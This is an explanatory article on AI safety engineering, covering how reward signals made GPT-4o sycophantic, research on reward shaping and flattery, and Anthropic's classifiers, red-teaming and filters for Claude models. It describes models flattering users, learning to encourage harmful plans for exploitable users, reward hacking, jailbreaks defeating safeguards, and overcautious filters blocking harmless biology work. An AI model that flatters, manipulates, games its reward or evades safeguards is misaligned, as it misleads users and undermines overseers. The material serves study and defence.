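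The users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of ratings it had just used as a reward. If training teaches a model to win users' approval by flattering them, the flattery will look like an improvement in a test that measures approval.

Manual tests by staff were the closest thing to an independent check. Some testers told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although by OpenAI's account they were more worried about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. A *New York Times* investigation, as summarised by The Decoder, gives a harsher account. A candidate called HH internally won the A/B tests because users came back more often, and the team responsible for ChatGPT's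 tone warned before the release that HH was too sycophantic. The two accounts conflict on whether anyone identified the problem in advance, but agree that good user metrics outweighed the doubts of expert testers, which Willison considers the biggest miss of the affair.

### Weighted sums and their alternatives

The usual way to combine rewards is a weighted sum:

R(x, y) = w₁ × r₁(x, y) + w₂ × r₂(x, y) + …

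A signal's influence depends on how widely its scores vary as well as on its weight, so a team that adjusts only the weights can misjudge it. If the ratings in the example varied twice as widely, so that the replies differed by 1.0 instead of 0.5, the flattering reply would win once the ratings' weight passed 23% instead of 37.5%.

A weighted sum also lets a high score on one signal make up for a low score on another. To prevent this, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, compare each score with that of a reference reply that counts as good enough, and then transform the difference:

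R(x, y) = log σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) + log σ(r₂ − r₂,ref) + …

Each σ is the probability that a reply beats the reference on one quality. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the judgements are independent, the total measures the chance that the reply beats the reference on every quality. In one example, one reply has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of two qualities, while another has chances of 45% and 99%. The two replies tie when their untransformed scores are added. With the transformation, training favours the balanced reply by a factor of 1.8. In experiments with a small version of Google's PaLM 2, the method made replies more helpful and more harmless than plain addition did, at every strength of the KL penalty.

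Multiplying the scores would still have favored the flattering reply about the business plan. If we read the four scores in the example as probabilities, the candid reply gets 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and the flattering one gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If we instead weight the logarithms of the scores, the flattering reply wins once user ratings carry more than 36.7% of the weight, almost the same threshold as with a weighted sum. A low score on any signal pulls the product down, and the candid reply scores low with users. Multiplication would have helped against cruder flattery. A reply that scored 0.3 on the primary signal and 0.95 on ratings would beat the candid one in an equally weighted sum, but lose by 0.285 to 0.32 under multiplication.

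### Centring and capping a reward

Another approach is to limit how much any single score can contribute. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose two principles. A reward should have an upper limit, and it should rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, called Preference as Reward (PAR), subtracts the score of a reference reply, which is centring, and passes the difference through σ, which caps it:

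R(x, y) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref))

This is the probability, under the Bradley–Terry formula and the reward model's scores, that the new reply would be preferred to the reference. Raising a score from 2 to 4 points above the reference adds about 0.10 to the reward, but going from 4 to 6 adds less than 0.02. The model therefore gains little from reaching extremely high scores, where the reward model is least reliable. The cap also makes training more stable, because the algorithm has to learn to predict future rewards and does this badly when they vary widely.

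Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, on about 33,000 examples. They had another language model compare its replies with its replies from before reinforcement learning. A length-adjusted score of 50% on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0 means no change.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unshaped | 0.1% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the mean | 0.0% |
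| Log-sigmoid formula of Wang and colleagues | 47.6% |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% |

Clipping failed completely, so a cap alone was evidently not enough. Perhaps the cap rose with the average score. Because the unshaped run collapsed, the difference also looks larger than it would be for a developer who stops training in time. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best version reached during training. It mainly lengthens the period in which the model is good. One of the four base models they tested, Qwen3-4B-Base, did not collapse even without shaping.

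These experiments used a single reward model, whereas OpenAI had a mix. Centring alone changes nothing in a weighted sum, because it subtracts the same amount from both replies to a prompt. A cap can change the result. If the ratings in the business plan example could not exceed 0.6, the flattering reply would have only a 0.2 advantage on them and would win only if ratings had more than 60% of the weight. However, the ratings could then no longer be used to distinguish a good reply from an excellent one. A cap also cannot correct a signal that ranks flattery first, because σ preserves the order of the scores. The GPT-4o update also failed differently from the unshaped runs. Their replies became plainly worse, whereas users in the A/B test liked the update, so its ratings need not have been extreme.

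### Rewards based on rules

Developers can also write rules and have a judge check each reply against them. For safety, the rules might require the model to refuse a request for help with a weapon without insulting the user. The result is an extra term in the reward:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) + v₁ × f₁(x, y) + v₂ × f₂(x, y) + …

Here f is the judge's estimate, from 0 to 1, of whether the reply meets a rule, and v is the reward or penalty for meeting it. Rules about dangerous requests would not have applied to the business plan. OpenAI would have needed a rule against sycophancy, which its Model Spec already discouraged.

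Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how large such a penalty should be. Their corrected reward subtracts λ whenever a reply endorses a user's false belief. The smallest λ that keeps training from making such replies more common is

λ = β × log(m₁ / m₀), or 0 if that is negative

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the starting model's agreeing replies, and m₀ the same average over its correcting replies. In the business plan example with ratings at 50%, λ is 0.1, exactly the flattering reply's lead. The penalty returns flattery to its share before training and no lower. It also requires a detector that recognises agreement with a false belief, often one that the user has only hinted at, and training can exploit the detector's errors. Shapira and colleagues did not test the formula in training.

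A badly worded grading rubric can cause sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) asked Claude Opus to write rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded replies that validate the user's views, and the social harmony rubric favoured avoiding contentious corrections, even of factual errors. The team then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a judge that used such rubrics. The model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test replies when the rubrics emphasised a value, and in 36.9% when they emphasised its opposite. The difference is modest, and the team had picked these 20 values because they seemed likely to cause the problem. With 20 random values, the effects went in both directions.

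### Does feedback make models sycophantic?

People seem to reward flattery. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes a 2,405-person experiment by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford. After a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot, participants were more certain they were right and less willing to apologise to the person they had quarrelled with. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again.

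The most direct test of thumbs ratings as a reward predates the GPT-4o update. Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users wanted support for harmful plans such as taking drugs, and the model learned to encourage these plans within a few rounds of training. When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to identify those users from hints about their character and behaved normally with everyone else. Standard tests often showed little or no increase in sycophancy, so OpenAI might not have caught a similar problem even if it had run them. Using judges to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation. The researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable, so the experiment shows what ratings can teach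 a model but provides little evidence of how often real ratings do so.

Ordinary reward models give more mixed results. Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score replies to factual questions in which the user stated a wrong belief, with 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies per question. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and the correcting replies scored higher for the rest. With best-of-n sampling, drawing more replies increased sycophancy on the prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and reduced it on the others.

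The human comparisons behind reward models also vary in how much they favor agreement with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how strongly replies in three datasets of these comparisons agreed with the user. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, people preferred the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Much of the preference for agreement was for correct claims, where agreeing is appropriate. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

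That contrast is relevant to a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues, who expect more sycophancy when people rate replies to their own prompts, because they then tend to reward agreement with their own mistakes. Chatbot Arena's voters and the people who click ChatGPT's rating buttons both rate replies to their own prompts. The comparison is suggestive at best, since the datasets also differ in their instructions, their subjects and the models that wrote the replies.

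Part of the problem arises before any training on preferences. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models, from the raw pre-trained stage to the finished assistant. Even the raw models shifted towards a wrong answer suggested in the prompt, and did so more when it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. When the user objected to a correct answer, the raw models mostly kept it, but every later version gave in more often than the raw model it came from, including versions trained on example replies but not yet on preferences. Training on preferences then made the Tülu-3 models less likely to give in and the OLMo-2 models more likely, so it does not always increase sycophancy. The tests used multiple-choice questions and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, so they may not predict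 how a large chatbot responds to someone's business plan.

### What OpenAI changed, and later measurements

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to try some updates with volunteers first. OpenAI said it was revising its use of feedback to put heavy weight on users' long-term satisfaction.

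The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI graded replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the grade as part of the reward in training GPT-5, which was released in August 2025. On a fixed set of test conversations, where lower is better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, the fast version of GPT-5 0.052 and the reasoning version 0.040. In early tests with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common with the fast version than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users. The baseline was the GPT-4o of that summer, not the withdrawn update. The figures from real use are more convincing, but they too depend on OpenAI's definition of sycophancy. A model trained on a sycophancy grade may also learn to avoid only the sycophancy that the grader detects.

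OpenAI updated the default model again in October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of its desired behaviour in sensitive conversations. The Decoder reported that users still missed GPT-4o's friendliness and that OpenAI brought back a warmer tone that same month.

OpenAI had also suspected that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, and later evidence supports this. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the user's message. Inappropriate agreement rose in every model. The increase averaged 7 points and ranged from 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of a different person had little effect.

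## Constitutional Classifiers, which filter a chatbot's replies as they are written

A filter does not change the model's weights, unlike the user ratings in the GPT-4o update. Anthropic's best-known filters, called Constitutional Classifiers, are meant to stop its model Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic introduced them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, according to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a computer chip for language models that also surveys how companies screen their traffic.

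Anthropic already trains Claude to refuse such requests, but users can get around this training with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. The company worries most about universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on most questions in a field. In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic argues that a non-expert would need months and dozens of questions to make a biological weapon. A jailbreak that works only once, or that makes the model's answers unreliable, would therefore help little. Anthropic is less sure about someone who gets a complete plan in one session and then works without the model.

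### From written rules to training data

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. The team started with a constitution, a list in ordinary language of the kinds of content the classifiers should allow and block. Anthropic's 2025 blog post about the work, also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but blocking recipes for mustard gas. This constitution is separate from the one Anthropic has for Claude's general behaviour.

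A classifier trained only on forbidden examples could learn to block anything about chemicals, so the team also lists allowed content. The list for chemical weapons allows school chemistry, cooking and cleaning products. It also allows harmful requests from other fields, such as how to counterfeit money, because this classifier is meant to block only chemical weapons content, and Claude's own training has to handle other harmful requests.

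Next, a language model without safety training wrote questions for every category on both lists, along with harmful and harmless replies. A second model removed replies that were refusals. The team then multiplied the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model invent further attacks. Finally, it added ordinary questions and replies from contractors to train the classifiers to recognize harmless use. Sharma and colleagues warn that training on attacks that do not work can make a classifier worse.

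The team can respond to a new threat by editing the constitution and generating new examples, without collecting and labelling real ones. But the classifiers learn the rules from the examples, so an edit takes effect only after retraining.

### Stopping a reply midway

The first version had two classifiers, both language models with extra training. The input classifier read the user's message. The output classifier read Claude's reply as Claude wrote it, and after every token it estimated the probability that the complete reply would be harmful. If the estimate passed a threshold, the system stopped the reply. This design was more complex than checking only finished replies, but it let users start reading before the reply was complete.

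Training such a classifier is awkward because the labels apply to whole replies, while the classifier has to judge unfinished ones. The team used this loss:

Loss = λ × L_text + Σₜ BCE(y, pₜ)

Here y is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a harmless one, and pₜ is the classifier's estimate, after t tokens, of the probability that the reply is harmful. BCE is binary cross-entropy, which is −log pₜ if the reply is harmful and −log(1 − pₜ) if it is harmless. L_text is the usual loss for predicting the next token, which the team kept to guard against overfitting, and λ sets its weight.

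During training, the team gradually replaced pₜ with the highest estimate so far in the reply. This matches how the classifier is used, because the system cannot take back a decision to stop. Using the highest estimate from the start could have made training unstable, since only one token in each reply would have provided a learning signal.

A classifier that does well on complete replies can still stop a harmful one too late. To test this, Sharma and colleagues took 10,000 replies to jailbreak attempts, of which the system blocked 96.7%. They cut off each reply where the output classifier would have stopped it, then had a judge check what was left for harmful information. The judge found some in 117 replies, so the system stopped too late in 1.17% of the attempts.

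### How the first version performed

The team first tested a prototype with a bug bounty, which offered outsiders prizes of up to $15,000 for finding flaws. An estimated 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours red-teaming the system, or attacking it to find weaknesses, by trying to make Claude answer ten forbidden questions. No entry got answers to all ten with even half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it useless as a product.

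A revised version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of allowed content. On 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts, it reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the chatbot. The share of refused conversations on Claude.ai rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, an increase that was not statistically significant.

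In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a demonstration version for a week, and 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days, but then four people did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The conditions helped the attackers, because an automatic grader showed them whether an answer was good enough and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week.

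### Reading question and answer together

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier. Further red-teaming had shown that separate classifiers could miss harm that is recognisable only when the question and answer are read together. The exchange classifier first reads the user's message, then checks the reply in small batches of tokens with the message still in context. The existing input classifier could do this without special training.

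To compare the designs, the team set both to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public chatbot dataset. Red-teamers then looked for a method that would get the chatbot to answer eight forbidden questions. A language model graded the answers against a rubric based on what a model without safeguards writes, and an answer counted if it earned at least half the score of the model without safeguards. The team counted it as a serious failure of the design if a method succeeded on more than five questions.

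Red-teamers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries to the old design and 2 in 226,000 to the exchange classifier, so the rate fell by about half. Four of the methods that beat the old design worked on all eight questions, and these took 27 hours on average to find. Only one method worked on all eight against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find. But the exchange classifier was based on Claude Haiku 3.5, a larger model than the one that had checked replies before, and the system needed 50% more compute than the old design.

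### A small classifier in front of a larger one

The team next combined a small classifier and a larger one in a cascade. Because the small one doesn't refuse anything itself, the team could accept many false alarms from it and set its threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks.

The small classifier needs about a third as much compute per exchange as the large one, and it passes roughly 10% of the traffic on to the large one. If the large classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses about 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units on average, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of that.

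The cascade system needed 5.4 times less compute than the first exchange classifier. Part of this reduction came from the new large classifier, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, which needed only a third of the compute its predecessor did. Cunningham and colleagues attribute that improvement largely to better engineering. Red-teamers found 5 serious failures in 569,000 queries to the cascade system, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier alone.

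OpenAI also uses a cascade to screen for biological risks. According to Cunningham and colleagues, its first stage only determines whether a conversation is about biology, whereas Anthropic's looks for attempted jailbreaks. Detecting a topic is easier, but a topic filter also sends harmless biology conversations, such as homework help, to the second stage.

### A probe on the model's own activations

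The small classifier used most of the cascade's compute, so the team replaced it with a linear probe on Claude's activations, which needs less. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces such probes to a 2016 method for finding out what information a model's internal states contain. Researchers later used them as safety monitors, and Google DeepMind now runs probes on its Gemini models to detect misuse for cyberattacks, as *Exstill* reports.

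The probe estimates the probability of harm after token t as

pₜ = σ(zₜ), where zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

Here ψₜ is the list of Claude's activations at that token, taken from all layers. W is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. To get the score zₜ, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight, sums the results and adds b. Training adjusts only W and b, so Claude does not change.

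The probe takes very little computation. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each activation. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or about 20,000 times as many. But a probe depends on the activations of one model, so developers have to train another probe for each new model.

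#### Smoothing the scores

The score for a single token can jump for no good reason, and one jump would be enough to stop a harmless reply. In training, the team therefore averages the scores over a sliding window of the last 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If 15 tokens score −3 and one scores 8, the average score is about −2.3, which corresponds to a 9% probability of harm. Without smoothing, the probe would assign the one high-scoring token a probability of more than 99.9%. A reply has to look harmful for many tokens in a row to reach a high average. Cunningham and colleagues found that windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens worked less well.

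When the probe is in use, the team replaces the window with an exponential moving average, in which older tokens gradually lose influence. The system then stores only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

#### Weighting the loss

The probe has the same problem as the first output classifier, because each label applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph about laboratory equipment, but only one goes on to discuss weapons. If such pairs are common, an ordinary loss pushes the estimated probability of harm for the shared paragraph towards 50%. That is a fair forecast of how the exchange will end, but the system should still let the harmless paragraph through.

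The solution is to give more weight to the positions where the probe's score is highest:

Loss = Σₜ wₜ × BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

The weights add up to 1, and the setting τ determines how unequal they are. When τ is close to 0, only the highest score counts, and when τ is very large, all positions count equally. The team used τ = 1.

For example, if an exchange has smoothed scores of −4, −4 and 3 at three positions, the last position gets 99.8% of the weight. The table compares the resulting loss with a plain average over the three positions.

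| Label of the exchange | Plain average | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.70 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.03 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe's low scores at first and high score at the end are correct. The plain average still penalizes the low scores, while the weighted loss hardly does. If the exchange is harmless, the high score is a false alarm, and the weighted loss penalizes it about three times as heavily as the plain average does. This is appropriate because a single false alarm is enough to stop a reply. The weighted loss still penalizes a probe that misses the harm entirely. If the probe gives a score of −4 throughout a harmful exchange, all positions have equal weight and the loss is about 4.

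The team tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teamers whose attacks were not in the training data. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of successful attacks, and using both reduced it most. With activations from all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded, fewer than with the cascade's small classifier and almost as few as with the large one. But the probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is a reason not to let it refuse anything on its own. Recorded attacks are also easier to stop than attacks by people who adapt to a defence.

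### Combining the probe with a classifier

In the final system, the probe checks every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also reads the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Suppose the probe gives a score of 2, which corresponds to an 88% probability of harm, and the classifier gives −3, or 5%. The combined score is −0.25, or 44%. A low classifier score can thus outweigh a moderately high probe score, but a very high probe score still has some effect on the result.

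As with panels of reward models, keeping both scores in the final decision makes sense if the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe and one classifier together also let through fewer attacks than two classifiers did. The team chose the best weights for the scores using the test data, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights did almost as well.

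Anthropic's blog post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that a model's activations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its output. This is plausible, but the lower correlation is only indirect evidence for it.

The team tested the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, a trial run alongside the live service. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage, which cleared more than 99% of them, leaving 0.05% of all traffic flagged. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run a model like Claude Opus 4.

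The table compares the four designs. Compute is relative to the old design, which the team rebuilt for the comparison.

| Design | Compute | Serious failures | Failures per 1,000 queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
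| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The clearest improvement is in compute, which fell by a factor of more than 40 from the exchange classifier to the final system. The improvement in refusals is smaller than Anthropic's blog post suggests. The post reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% is the increase in refusals measured in 2025 on a sample of 5,000 conversations. The final system refused about a third less often than the rebuilt old design, but more often than either of the two intermediate designs. The researchers measured these rates on different models and at different times, so small differences may not mean much. A flag rate also doesn't measure how many flags were wrong, though most probably are when harmful requests are very rare.

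### What the red-teaming results establish

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, with prizes of up to $35,000, and found one serious failure. None found a universal jailbreak, which here means a method that gets answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. This is good evidence that the system makes misuse hard work. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that an earlier version of the classifiers also greatly increased the time and skill an attacker needed.

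No one in the bounty programme got a model protected by the cascade of two classifiers to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unprotected model. But Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts working outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The bounty results therefore underestimated what more skilled attackers could do.

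The failure rates also rest on very few events. If the old design and the exchange classifier were equally strong, and every query had the same small chance of succeeding, a result at least as favourable to the exchange classifier as the observed 13 failures against 2 would still occur about one time in four. The final system had one failure in 198,000 queries, but the 95% confidence interval for its true rate extends to 0.028 per thousand, which is higher than the old design's measured rate. The three new designs together had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, and chance alone would produce an advantage that large over the old design only about 4% of the time. The new approach is therefore probably more robust, but there are too few failures to rank the three new designs.

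Even these calculations are too generous, because queries are not independent trials. A red-teamer may refine a single idea over thousands of queries, and adding or removing one gifted participant could change the result. The rates are also harder to compare because the tests changed. For the cascade and the final system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants sample questions with their rubrics, and paid more for methods that worked on every question. These changes should have helped the attackers, which makes the later results more impressive.

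Anthropic also ran the tests of its own product, choosing the questions, deciding what counted as a failure and grading the answers with its own language models. Government institutes in Britain and the United States and the research organisation FAR.AI also attacked versions of the system, but the paper does not give their results separately. The grading can overstate or understate how harmful an answer is. In the first bounty, many of the best entries earned points with long, general answers that would have been little help in making a weapon.

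Attacks that get past the classifiers often make the chatbot's answers worse. The team tested two of these attacks on Claude Opus 4 with GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. A successful attacker may therefore get bad advice, but the difference between the two attacks suggests that others could reduce accuracy less.

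### Attacks and gaps since deployment

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since it introduced the classifiers in May 2025. The bug bounty and outside red-teamers had found some in private, and Anthropic had taken longer to fix them than it had hoped. The claim about public jailbreaks covers only universal ones, which may limit how reassuring it is. In June 2026 a jailbreak led the US government to order the suspension of access to two newer Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic classed it as potentially "narrow, non-universal" and continued to say that nobody had found a universal one (Willison, 2026).

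Automation has since made human red-teaming hours a less useful measure of security. An October 2026 update to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* describes an automated red-teaming system that the company tested on three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. On eight questions for each generation, the system beat the best human entry from that year's bug bounties in 23 of 24 cases and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. Anthropic can use such a system to find and fix weaknesses sooner, but attackers with capable models could also automate their search for weaknesses.

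A classifier also protects only the traffic it checks. During the first bug bounty, a programming error let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply, and Cunningham and colleagues later warned that infrastructure bugs can be as useful to an attacker as a jailbreak. A much larger gap was on Anthropic's platforms for human feedback, where the blocking classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A setting intended for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people vetted by outside vendors had access to these platforms.

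Anthropic afterwards had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything that people had written there. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clear misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, but that similar gaps it did not know about were now more likely.

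## The filters on Claude Fable 5 and the harmless requests they blocked

Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general release on 9 June 2026, with filters deliberately set to block almost every question about biology. By comparison, the Constitutional Classifiers it tried out in December 2025 flagged 0.05% of traffic. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and which Anthropic gave only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic had at first considered models of this class too dangerous to release because they are so good at finding software vulnerabilities. The company now believed its filters were strong enough to keep those skills from people who would misuse them.

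### Fallback to a weaker model

Fable 5 launched with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The classifiers look for harmful requests and replies. When one flags something, Fable 5 does not answer. In most cases Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model from earlier in the year, answers instead, according to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026). The user sees a notice of the switch.

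Anthropic is trying to prevent people from misusing abilities that only its strongest models have. Opus 4.8 lacks those abilities, so it can answer flagged questions as a fallback without defeating the purpose of the filter. A student whose question about how viruses copy themselves is flagged still gets a good explanation, but from Opus 4.8 instead of the model she chose.

### The safety margin

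Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes which cybersecurity requests the company's classifiers block. They block clearly harmful requests, such as building a chain of software exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities, which both attackers and defenders do. They also block requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful. Anthropic calls this last group the safety margin, and it made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

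The width of the margin depends on the classifier's threshold. Suppose a classifier reads a million harmless requests and 100 harmful ones. The scores of the harmless requests follow a bell curve centred on 0 and those of the harmful requests follow one centred on 3, both with a standard deviation of 1.

| Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,300 | 50 |
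| 2 | 23,000 | 16 |
| 1 | 159,000 | 2 |
| 0 | 500,000 | 0.1 |

Each reduction in the threshold blocks more harmless requests per additional harmful request caught than the one before. Lowering it from 2 to 1 catches about 14 more harmful requests and blocks 136,000 more harmless ones, or about 10,000 for each harmful request caught. Lowering it from 1 to 0 catches only two more harmful requests and blocks another 341,000 harmless ones, or about 160,000 for each.

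Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how bad each kind of error is. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, H the harm from answering a harmful request, and C the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is the better choice when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + H)

If H is 10,000 times C, the developer should block any request with more than about one chance in 10,000 of being harmful, even though nearly all requests near that line are harmless. A fallback lowers C, because the user gets a weaker answer instead of none, and so it justifies more false positives. If it cuts C to a fifth, the line moves to about one chance in 50,000. This reasoning is weak because nobody can estimate H well for a biological weapon. Anthropic in effect chooses the figure, and its users bear most of C.

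The margin also limits the harm from some jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks unlock only one narrow behaviour, and a weak one may let through only requests in the margin, which are very unlikely to be harmful. Outsiders can therefore defeat a filter without reaching anything dangerous, and then disagree with the developer about how serious that is. Anthropic is drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how little effort an attack then requires, and how easily other people can get hold of the technique.

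### Why Anthropic did not wait for better filters

Biology is a hard subject for a classifier because harmful and beneficial work can look the same. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists make by growing the pathogen the vaccines protect against. Another is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Someone who wants to make a weapon can present the work as ordinary research of this kind. Anthropic's tests had also suggested that Fable 5 could give such a person significant help they could not find elsewhere.

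Blocking nearly the whole subject is much quicker than teaching a classifier these distinctions, so Anthropic started there and refined the classifier after the launch. It said that waiting for better safeguards would have delayed general access by weeks or months, not only for biologists but also for people who wanted the model for programming or office work. Dianne Na Penn, the company's head of product management, told Fortune at the launch that Anthropic knew the filters would block some harmless requests but wanted to make the model generally available as soon as it safely could.

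This is a reasonable argument for everyone outside biology. It is weaker for biologists, who went without access so that the model could be released early, although they still had Opus 4.8 and were no worse off than before. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in an early launch, because it had confidentially filed for its stock market listing just over a week before.

### How many people the filters affected

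Examples of requests that set off the cybersecurity and biology filters soon spread online. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* said the filters seemed quite sensitive and could be frustrating, but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use them. Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model and called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

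According to SecurityBrief Asia, Anthropic said it had tuned the filters conservatively and that fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This is a share of sessions, so the share of requests must be smaller. If each session has 20 requests, and each request has the same independent chance of triggering a fallback, 5% of sessions corresponds to about 0.26% of requests. With five requests per session, it would be about 1%. Both estimates are well above the 0.05% in the December test, though Anthropic gave only an upper limit and real flags come in clusters rather than independently.

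The average also doesn't show how unevenly the fallbacks were distributed. If 3% of sessions involved biology and nearly all of those fell back, the total could still be under 5%, and most programmers would not have noticed a filter that made Fable 5 useless to a biologist. Most of the fallbacks were probably false positives, since Anthropic had chosen to block almost all of biology.

### The safeguard that users could not see

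Users could tell when the cybersecurity and biology filters had acted, but Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that was hidden from them. Anthropic described it in one paragraph of the system card, a 319-page document on the model's safety. When the safeguard detected a request for help with frontier AI development, such as building the infrastructure for training large models, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would limit the answer's quality without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic.

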